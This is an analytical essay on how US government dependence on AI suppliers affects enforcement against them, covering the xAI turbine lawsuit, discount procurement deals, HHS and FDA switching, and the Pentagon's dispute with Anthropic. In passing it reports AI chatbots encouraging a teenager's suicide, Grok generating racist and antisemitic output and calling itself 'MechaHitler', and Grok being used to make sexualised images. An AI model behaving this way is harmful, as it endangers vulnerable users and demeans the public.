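# Government dependence on AI suppliers and its effect on holding them accountable

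## What holds an AI company to account when the government is also its customer

Governments buy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) from a few companies, and they also enforce the laws those companies must obey. These two roles conflicted in 2026 in a case against xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX. xAI runs gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre. In April the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it had installed at least 27 turbines without air permits. The federal government could have brought such a case itself but had not. In June the US Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked the court to let it join the NAACP's case and then to dismiss the case, partly because the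 armed forces use Grok. An official of the Department of War (the Pentagon) declared that Grok's availability was "a matter of paramount national security".

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. She ruled that the government could join the case but had no right to end a citizen's suit on its own, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. Four days later, the department asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection, according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On 30 October, she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP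 lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The court has not yet ruled on xAI's liability.

Southaven is a slightly unusual example, because the alleged harm comes from making the product and falls on the neighbours. The more common worry is consumer harm, meaning injury to the public from the product itself, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide. Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote that chatbots "are products like any other" and that their makers have to comply with consumer protection law. An agency that buys the same company's model may have no complaint, because the software works for it at a good price and the harm falls on other people.

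Contract enforcement and law enforcement need separate names because they protect different people. In contract enforcement, a buyer holds a supplier to what it promised the buyer. In law enforcement, a public body or a court holds a company to rules that protect everyone. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a drift towards "regulation by contract" in military AI, in which agreements between the government and individual vendors set the working rules. Such agreements bind only the parties who signed them, and those parties do not include members of the public such as the parents of an injured teenager.

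An agency depends on a supplier when it cannot stop using that supplier without serious cost or loss of function. US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to figures in Caputo (2026), *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, but the count doesn't show how many of those uses agencies could drop immediately. Discounted deals may draw agencies into dependence, as Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI brings premium risks to public procurement* warned. Agencies can also depend on a company they never chose. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that Anthropic's Claude models run inside Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that are already common across the federal government.

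### Who can act, and with what

The buying agency has the most immediate tools. It can withhold payment, terminate a contract or decline to renew it. The government can also bar the company from new government contracts, either for a fixed term (debarment) or while an investigation or litigation runs (suspension). Exclusion depends on whether the company can be trusted now, so a company that has done serious harm can still be eligible for contracts.

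Federal regulators enforce particular statutes. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue orders and penalties under the Clean Air Act, or seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The FTC polices unfair or deceptive practices, a mandate it described to the Senate as broad (FTC, 2026). How forcefully it uses that mandate varies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Alphabet, to answer questions about chatbots and children, using a power meant for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. A year later it opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), and by mid-October it had subpoenaed both (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Answering a subpoena takes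 some of a company's lawyers' time, but a subpoena is a step in an investigation, not a sanction.

Criminal charges against a company are a matter for prosecutors, who can also agree to drop them later if the company pays and reforms.

State attorneys general have been quicker than the federal government to go to court. Florida filed what its attorney general's office called the first state-led suit against OpenAI (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit names the chief executive personally and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and the surrender of profits (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’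 in new lawsuit*, 2026). A week later, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, 2026).

Private plaintiffs can sue for damages. Plaintiffs filed seven suits together in California courts in November 2025, some alleging wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The NAACP's case is a citizen suit, an unusual type of case in which a private party enforces a public statute and nearly all of any penalty goes to the US Treasury. Foreign regulators can fine a company or restrict its products in their own territory. They don't have to consider whether the Pentagon would lose a supplier, though a foreign government that buys from the same company faces a similar problem.

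The federal officials who want Grok for the armed forces and the regulatory commissioners who might pursue its maker now all answer to the president. Congress could previously protect the heads of regulators such as the FTC from dismissal by the president. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, closing what Caputo describes as a ninety-year settlement. State attorneys general, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs still do not answer to the president.

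### Which remedies cost the government its supplier

When a government depends on an AI company, it is more useful to rank enforcement powers by how much using them would hurt the government than to rank them from mild to severe by their effect on the company, as is usually done.

| Remedy | Who brings or orders it | What the government loses as a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Federal agencies | New contracts with the company, unless an agency writes a waiver |
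| Non-renewal | The buying agency | The product, on a date the agency picks |
| Injunction | A court, at the request of a regulator, a state or a private plaintiff | Often nothing; the product itself, if the order reaches models or power that government and public share |
| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | Nothing directly, but a conviction can lead to exclusion |
| Fines and civil penalties | Regulators and courts | Nothing, unless the sum threatens the company's survival |
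| Damages | Courts, in private suits | Nothing, with the same exception |

Exclusion ranks highest because an agency that excludes a company loses it as a supplier and cannot go on signing new contracts with it as before. When a company pays a fine, the government's software keeps running.

The exception for ruinous sums could apply here, but only if a court counted many violations separately. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation at Southaven. A single violation lasting a year would come to about $45 million, which a company building data centres on this scale can presumably find. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as its own violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, and the government might start to worry about its supplier. Florida's $10,000 per violation would reach $10 billion if a court counted a million users separately. A judge who fears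 for the company can set a penalty well below these maximums.

Injunctions are harder to assess because their effects on the government vary so much. An order to stop advertising a chatbot to children, or to correct a misleading safety claim, would not affect the government's version, but an order to withdraw a model that both consumers and agencies use would. At Southaven, the NAACP wants the turbines shut off until xAI has permits, and losing that electricity could affect consumer and government services alike. The Pentagon uses a separate version, the Grok Gov Model, but this offers little protection if it needs the same data centres. In its declaration, the Pentagon identified the danger as limits on energy supply or on reserve computing capacity.

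If dependence on an AI supplier changes how the government behaves, it should make officials most reluctant to exclude the supplier from government contracts or seek injunctions that cut into supply. It should make them somewhat reluctant to bring criminal charges, because a conviction can lead to exclusion, but should hardly affect ordinary fines. The effect should also be stronger for federal officials than for a state attorney general, who isn't responsible for finding the Pentagon a replacement model.

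### Leniency, leverage, or neither

The central claim is that officials are lenient towards a company they cannot replace, because they hesitate to damage it, and that the company learns to remind them of their dependence. The Southaven pollution suit supplies evidence of both, in the government's motion and in a brief that xAI itself filed on 12 October, when the government was asking an appeals court to pause the suit. xAI offered its military customer as a reason for delay. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes the brief: "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". The appeals court refused the pause, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

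A more hopeful view is that the state can use its buying power to control suppliers, because it is a very large customer. Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025) reported a British proposal for government to negotiate with the biggest cloud companies as a single customer. In principle, a government could use the same buying power to demand safer products for the public, without waiting years for a court to rule.

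A government's leverage as a customer is limited. US agencies buy most of their AI under rules for commercial products, and Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains that those rules limit what the government can require beyond market custom. A threat to leave also works only if the government can leave. A government that has built its operations around one supplier has much less leverage than one with several good suppliers, however large the contract. A government may also use its leverage for purposes other than protecting consumers. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in 2026, for example, the dispute was over limits on military use, not injury to consumers.

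The sceptical view is that dependence hardly matters. A company with political allies, good lobbyists or a weak statute in its favour might escape punishment whether or not any agency uses its product. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, takes roughly this view of Southaven. The government joined that citizen suit to argue for dismissal, which it had never done before in a citizen suit against a private defendant. The paper links this to favourable treatment of aligned parties and to the administration's broad claims of executive power. *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) adds energy policy as a factor. Successive presidents have wanted more discretion to speed up the infrastructure they like and block what they dislike, and that conflict now includes data centres.

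The details of the government's motion support the sceptics more than its rhetoric does. Only the injunction could have cut off Grok's electricity, but the department also asked the judge to dismiss the claim for penalties, which would have gone almost entirely to the Treasury. It argued that she should not review its reasons, including national security. The department also had a milder option, because the Clean Air Act blocks a citizen suit when the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. Coleman notes that the department usually stops citizen suits this way. If the government had only needed the turbines, it could have sued xAI, taken a penalty and negotiated a timetable for permits that kept the power on. The department anticipated this objection, arguing that forcing it to prosecute would take away its discretion to do nothing. That argument is about presidential power and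 would apply even if the army did not use Grok.

Mississippi's support for xAI also suggests a motive other than dependence, since the state has no military targeting system to keep running. Its environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit, and its governor later opposed the suit on the ground that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. Dependence could still be a motive, since officials can have more than one. The Pentagon's declaration describes specific uses of Grok, including support for strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. But it also lists two other models, along with Grok, as fit for critical work on classified networks.

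### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing cases is a better way to test the explanations than looking at xAI alone. xAI is a supplier, a political ally and a large investor all at once, so its case fits every explanation and cannot show which is right.

The most telling comparison would be between different remedies against the same company. If government dependence weakens accountability, a supplier that harms the public would face roughly normal fines but escape exclusion from government contracts and any order that interrupts supply. Political favour or hostility would instead make all of these remedies more lenient or more severe together. Weak law would produce weak remedies against every company, whether or not it supplies the government.

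It would also help to compare how regulators treat different companies over the same harm. The seven recipients of the FTC's 2025 orders are a reasonable place to start, since they include both government suppliers, such as OpenAI and xAI, and consumer companies, such as Snap. If the agency eventually acts against similar chatbots, which companies it spares will be evidence of whether it is more lenient with suppliers. Its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic already count against the strongest form of the leniency claim, in which regulators leave suppliers entirely alone, but they are little guide to penalties. The FTC's chairman was still signalling a cautious approach to chatbots in June 2026, according to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, and the investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed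 a self-regulation accord at the White House.

States have sued where the federal government has only asked questions, which fits the idea that dependence on AI suppliers restrains federal enforcers. But party could explain the Oregon and Virginia suits just as well, because both attorneys general are Democrats suing Musk's companies under a Republican president. The Florida suit against OpenAI is better evidence, because Florida's attorney general is a Republican, like the president.

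A supplier changing its consumer product because a government customer insisted would be evidence for the claim about buying power, but a contract that secures better uptime for the agency would not.

Evidence is hardest to collect on cases that nobody brings. When an agency quietly decides not to investigate, it files no motion for researchers to read. The government explained itself over Southaven only because Congress had given the NAACP a right to sue. A low number of enforcement actions can therefore indicate leniency only when compared with a separate measure of harm, such as consumer complaints or private lawsuits.

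## How agencies come to depend on an AI supplier

Few US agencies planned to depend on a particular AI company. They accepted an offer that cost almost nothing, gave the tool to all their staff, and built some of their work around it before the offer expired.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered government agencies their chatbots for $1, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47. The offers came through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates government-wide discounts directly with technology companies. OpenAI's and Google's prices covered a whole agency for a year. Anthropic's price was $1 per user according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), though other accounts describe a flat $1. Either way, hardly any officials had to find money in a budget before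 they started using a chatbot.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 and added Claude for the whole workforce that December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*.

The published user numbers come from the companies and from GSA, which has an interest in showing that its OneGov programme works. OpenAI said in September 2026 that over a million government employees had access to ChatGPT (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), but that figure doesn't show how many use it, let alone depend on it. GSA credits OneGov with $1.4 billion in savings on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That is more people than the civilian government employs, so GSA presumably included the armed forces or counted some people more than once. Anthropic reports growth in use rather than total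 users. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, that weekly users of its government version have risen about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. This growth may have started from a small base, but it is still striking because at the end of February the president ordered every agency to stop using Claude.

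### From a dollar to a usage bill

| Company | Offer from August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half price on usage until 31 December 2028, no minimum spend |
| Anthropic | $1, reportedly per user | A one-month extension to 31 October 2026, then 40% off usage, no minimum spend |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | An extension in September 2026, a lapse on 15 November, then a second extension to 28 February 2027 |

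Google's deal with GSA lapsed on a Sunday, but by that Tuesday GSA's website showed a new end date, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Google refused to comment. Gemini therefore remains nearly free for agencies until the end of February, while Google's two rivals charge for every token (the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use).

Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude will pay much more under the new discounts than they did before. Both deals reportedly give a percentage off rather than a fixed price, so an agency's bill still rises if the company raises its list price or if staff use the tool more. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites two analyst firms on these costs. Gartner has warned that usage pricing makes costs hard to predict, and Tracy Woo of Forrester has pointed out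 that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. The article describes agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

The new terms do favour the buyer in one way, because they set no minimum spend. An agency that stops using Claude stops paying for it, which is better than being stuck with a long licence. But the agency may not be able to stop in practice.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new discounts are also open to state and local governments, and California had already arranged half-price Claude for all its state agencies in June (Constantin 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). States have led the way in suing AI companies, but they now have more to lose by doing so. California sued OpenAI two months after OpenAI opened its discount to the states, so the offer alone did not deter California. A suit against Anthropic would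 be a harder test for California because its own agencies use Claude.

### The health department's notice

On 19 October 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's dollar offer was due to end, HHS gave notice that it planned to buy Claude through a sole-source award, a contract given to one company without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that HHS wanted a limited award to keep the service going until it could hold a competition. HHS listed its needs as chat, drafting, summarising, data-analysis workflows, access to applications and administrative controls. It argued that only Claude could meet them, because Claude is Anthropic's own family of models and "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

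This argument is circular. If the requirement is to go on using Claude, only Claude can meet it, and the same reasoning would justify never changing supplier. The list of functions doesn't justify choosing only Claude either, since ChatGPT and Gemini also chat, draft and summarise. HHS was testing a new Google service for government that same week, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies*.

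Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. Tillipman paraphrased the department's reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", and said that if switching had become too difficult or expensive, the agency had negotiated poorly despite the warnings. Tillipman also thought the services sounded too general to justify a sole-source award.

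HHS had managed without Claude for about a month earlier in the year. On 2 March, after a presidential order that grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the department cut off its employees' access and told them to move to other approved tools, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. A court then blocked the order, and GSA announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Swift (2026), in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, reported that federal workers were learning within days that they could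 log back in. The department must have lost some work during that month, but its experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else will do.

HHS could have made a better argument for a short bridging contract. GSA did not announce what would replace the dollar offer until 27 October. On 19 October, HHS had already given Claude to its whole workforce and was less than two weeks from having no agreed price for it, so it was reasonable to want a bridging contract. But HHS knew from the start that the offer was temporary, and it could have begun a competition months earlier.

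HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. It does not appear to have announced the value of the award or named any winners of the planned competition, which is supposed to give several companies a place on one purchasing agreement.

The notice could matter again if Anthropic ever did something that deserved exclusion, because HHS officials have already written much of the argument for a waiver. A waiver is a written decision that an agency has a compelling reason to contract with an excluded company, and HHS would need one to contract with Anthropic.

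### Elsa's move from Claude to Gemini

The best evidence that Claude is replaceable comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an internal assistant that helps staff read, summarise and compare documents about drugs and medical devices. Elsa originally ran on Claude. According to NOTUS, when the February order came, the FDA told staff in a banner on an internal website that Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become the main model. The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May, and *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) confirms that the agency moved the tool from Claude to Gemini. If the move was complete by that release, it took less than ten weeks.

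The FDA switched its Elsa system from Claude to Gemini faster than outsiders expected. In March, Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, advised drug companies to treat the change as a period of heightened risk. Elsa is a retrieval system that searches the FDA's own documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Chew and Yang expected that the FDA would have to re-engineer and retest the whole system, and possibly move it to a different cloud.

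The FDA may not have needed to move Elsa to a different cloud. Chew and Yang place the original Elsa in Amazon's government cloud, but Athni says it ran in Google's cloud from the beginning. If Athni is right, the FDA avoided one of the most laborious parts of switching suppliers. The agency also had its second supplier in place before the order came, which most agencies with a custom tool can't count on.

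It is also unclear how well the new version works, because the FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 lists new features but does not compare its accuracy with the old version's. The old version may not have been hard to match, since staff had complained about invented studies and inconsistent answers while Elsa ran on Claude. Nevertheless, one anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS on the day of the ban that "there is no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. This is only one person's view, but it was based on experience with the tools.

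The switch from Anthropic to Google also left the FDA more deeply committed to its supplier. Along with Elsa 4.0, the FDA announced that it had merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform and begun connecting Elsa to it. Staff used to bring documents to the tool. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," said Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer. Google supplies both the model and the cloud it runs in, so leaving Google would be a much larger job than leaving Anthropic was. The Elsa case is good evidence that an agency can change supplier early, before it has built very much, but weaker evidence that the FDA could do it again.

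### What makes switching expensive

Switching cost is the one-off cost of moving work, data and staff to another supplier. It has several parts, and the events of March 2026 revealed most of them.

HHS staff lost data and logs first. Raw Story, relaying a report in The Hill, said they lost chats and coding projects built on Claude, with no time to save them. Raw Story blamed Anthropic for the shutdown, but the email that NOTUS saw came from HHS's own technology office. This loss is the easiest part to fix. Staff need a few weeks' notice and the agency needs a right to export its records, and the agency can write these terms into the contract.

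Prompts and workflows take more effort to move to another model. Chew and Yang describe Elsa's prompt templates, and the indexes it uses to find relevant passages, as tuned to Claude's behaviour. Instructions that work well with one model can produce worse results with another, so someone has to check each one.

Security authorisation limits which replacements an agency can consider. Cloud services that handle sensitive federal data need approval under a programme called FedRAMP. According to Chew and Yang, Gemini had approval at the highest level in March, while ChatGPT Enterprise was still going through the process. By September, OpenAI was also offering its models in FedRAMP-authorised environments, so an agency planning the same switch today would have more choice.

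Staff habits are the hardest part of this dependence to measure. The FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is surely too pessimistic, because a reviewer who has learned to give a model clear instructions and check its answers keeps most of that skill when the model changes. But people also learn a particular tool's weaknesses, and they have to learn the new tool's from scratch.

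The last part is testing the replacement. An agency can skip the tests, announce a quick and cheap migration, and discover the errors later. At the FDA, those errors could have legal consequences. Chew and Yang point out that if reviewers use both models on the same drug application, the official record may contain inconsistent analysis, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court. So a short changeover, such as Elsa's, does not prove that the switching cost is low unless the agency also publishes its test results.

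A contract's price is a poor measure of how much an agency depends on the supplier. One State Department bureau had bought $18,960 of Anthropic's services, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026), and the Office of Personnel Management was only piloting Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Dropping Anthropic looks easy in both cases. But HHS had Claude across an entire department at a nominal price, so its spending would have greatly understated its dependence.

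### When a threat to exclude is credible

With these costs in view, it is possible to state when a government can credibly threaten to drop a supplier. The threat is credible only if the harm that exclusion would avoid is greater than the switching cost plus the loss of function during the change:

harm avoided > switching cost + (months of disruption × loss per month)

In an invented example, excluding a company would avoid $60 million of harm. Switching to another supplier would cost $40 million and take nine months, during which the agency would lose $5 million a month in work it couldn't do properly. The total of $85 million is more than the harm avoided, so the agency's threat to exclude the company is empty, and a well-informed company will know it. If the agency could take its data with it and already had a second supplier, switching would cost $15 million and take three months. The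 total would fall to $30 million, making the threat credible.

Changing one thing at a time in the same invented example shows where the improvement comes from.

| Invented case | Switching cost | Loss of function | Total | Threat over $60m of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in | $40m | 9 months, $45m | $85m | Empty |
| Cheaper switch, same delay | $15m | 9 months, $45m | $60m | No gain from carrying it out |
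| Same cost, faster switch | $40m | 3 months, $15m | $55m | Just credible |
| Cheaper and faster | $15m | 3 months, $15m | $30m | Credible |

With these numbers, shortening the disruption helps more than cutting the one-off cost. An agency that can afford only one precaution might do better to keep a second supplier ready than to pay for perfectly portable data, though different numbers could reverse that.

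The harm avoided is the hardest figure to estimate, particularly for consumer harm. Excluding a company from government contracts leaves its chatbot on the market, so exclusion helps the public only if it pushes the company to fix the product. If a chatbot does $240 million of harm and exclusion has a one-in-four chance of getting it fixed, the expected harm avoided is the $60 million in the example. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected harm avoided is $12 million, and even the well-prepared agency should keep its supplier.

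The agency pays for switching suppliers, while the benefit goes to people outside it. An agency head who looks only at the agency's own budget would refuse to spend $30 million to prevent $60 million of harm to others. Portable data and a second supplier make it affordable for the government as a whole to exclude a supplier, but they don't give that official a reason to do it.

A threat to exclude a supplier must also hurt the company, so the end of the near-free deals may have given the government more leverage. A supplier that charges a dollar would lose almost no current revenue if excluded, only possible future revenue, whereas one paid by usage could lose substantial income. Anthropic put the savings from its new agreement at $1 billion. If that figure simply reflects a 40% discount from the list price, agencies would still pay about $1.5 billion over whatever period the estimate covers.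 The company would presumably work to keep that revenue.

Governments do not always weigh the cost of switching suppliers before they act. The president ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic over six months because of a dispute about military use, and HHS disabled employees' access within three days. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the switching cost beforehand. The rule applies to officials who consider the consequences first, but a president who doesn't mind the cost can carry out a threat that would be empty under the rule.

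### Shared platforms and falling prices

Shared platforms should make lock-in less of a worry. GSA runs one, USAi, that offers agencies models from several companies. When the order against Anthropic came, GSA removed the company from USAi and from its main schedule of approved suppliers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). About a month later it put Anthropic's products back. For ordinary office tasks such as drafting an email, changing models on a platform like this should annoy some staff but cause little other disruption, because the platform has already passed its security checks and users keep the same login.

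A shared platform adds less flexibility for tools like Elsa, where the work is in the prompts, document search and testing. The platform is also no longer free, according to a headline by Will. An agency with access to several models may still not treat them as substitutes. HHS had offered its staff ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but it still told the market that only Claude would meet its needs.

A platform with three companies on it lets the government drop any one of them, but not all three at once. If all three cause the same kind of harm, such as by selling chatbots that endanger children, the government can make an example of one company but can't credibly threaten the industry.

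Falling token prices offer only limited help against lock-in. Switching suppliers mostly takes people's time, to rewrite prompts, obtain authorisations and check results, and lower prices do not reduce that work. Nor do they guarantee lower bills. Anthropic reports that federal civilian use rose 20-fold in a year. At that rate of growth, the price of a given amount of use would have to fall by 95% in a year just to keep the bill level. Cheaper tokens would also encourage agencies to find more uses for the model, all of which would have to be moved if the agency switched suppliers. Lower prices could help an agency that keeps a second supplier running alongside the first, because paying for both would be easier to afford.

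## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Anthropic

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days in March 2026. The Pentagon took until October because Claude was already running inside classified intelligence and targeting systems. Some outside researchers doubt that the Pentagon has completely stopped.

### What the Pentagon bought in July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The choice of xAI was slightly surprising, because the president had threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and the company's Grok chatbot had recently produced many racist and antisemitic comments, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler".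 That very public failure of a consumer product seems to have had little effect on the award.

The public learned what was in the contracts more than a year later, after The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the records and obtained over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals for much more than software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, advise it on AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises with its staff. The military could in turn give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on operational missions and threats.

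The contracts also require the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf has a point, since a government that learns about a model's dangers mainly from the company that made it would find it hard to hold that company accountable. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute that followed.

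An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, is the clearest sign of how closely the two sides work. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, described the engineers as working "in lockstep" with the department. The other companies may have similar arrangements, but The Intercept was still waiting for their papers on classified work. The government blacked out all of the amendment's section headed "System Oversight".

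### GenAI.mil and the Maven targeting system

Most people at the Pentagon who use AI probably do so through GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Nextgov, the trade publication that published Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the platform had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026.

Commercial models have a smaller but more serious role in the Maven Smart System, a platform that commanders use to choose and strike targets. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as its main partner. Google withdrew the following year, when thousands of its employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir took over. The platform combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its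 AI tools, which include large language models, use that data to make recommendations about targets. Taxpayers paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

Claude entered classified work through Palantir, which was already approved for it. In early March 2026, models from Google, OpenAI and xAI were not yet in use on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had contracts with four frontier AI suppliers, but its classified users could use only one supplier's model. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* had listed Maven among the platforms on which all four companies' models would run, so the plan was to give the military more choice than it had at the height of the dispute.

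### Anthropic's two limits

The military had used Claude since 2024 under a special usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would pick a target and launch the strike. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

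In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put such a clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve its concern.

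Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that its product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

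These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the Pentagon needs it. The threat of compulsion is some of the best evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Hegseth's confidence about other vendors may also have been premature. A few days earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official expected rivals to accept the same clause, but that people familiar with the talks were much less sure. OpenAI said it would need a new or modified agreement before doing any classified work.

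Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Both men also told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon during the phase-out, because the military could not yet manage without it. The president threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

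### Replacing Claude during a war

On 27 February, the day of the ban, the Pentagon finalised a deal with OpenAI for classified networks, which gave it a partial replacement for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the deal as "definitely rushed". The Pentagon soon reached similar agreements with Google and xAI, and on 1 May it announced a larger group. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Google, which had signed earlier that week. DW, the German broadcaster, counted all seven and noted that the deals left Anthropic out. Fewer than seven are good substitutes for Claude, because Nvidia mainly makes chips and Amazon Web Services mainly rents out computing.

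Signing these companies was much quicker than removing Claude. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, by 1 September. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that same month that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

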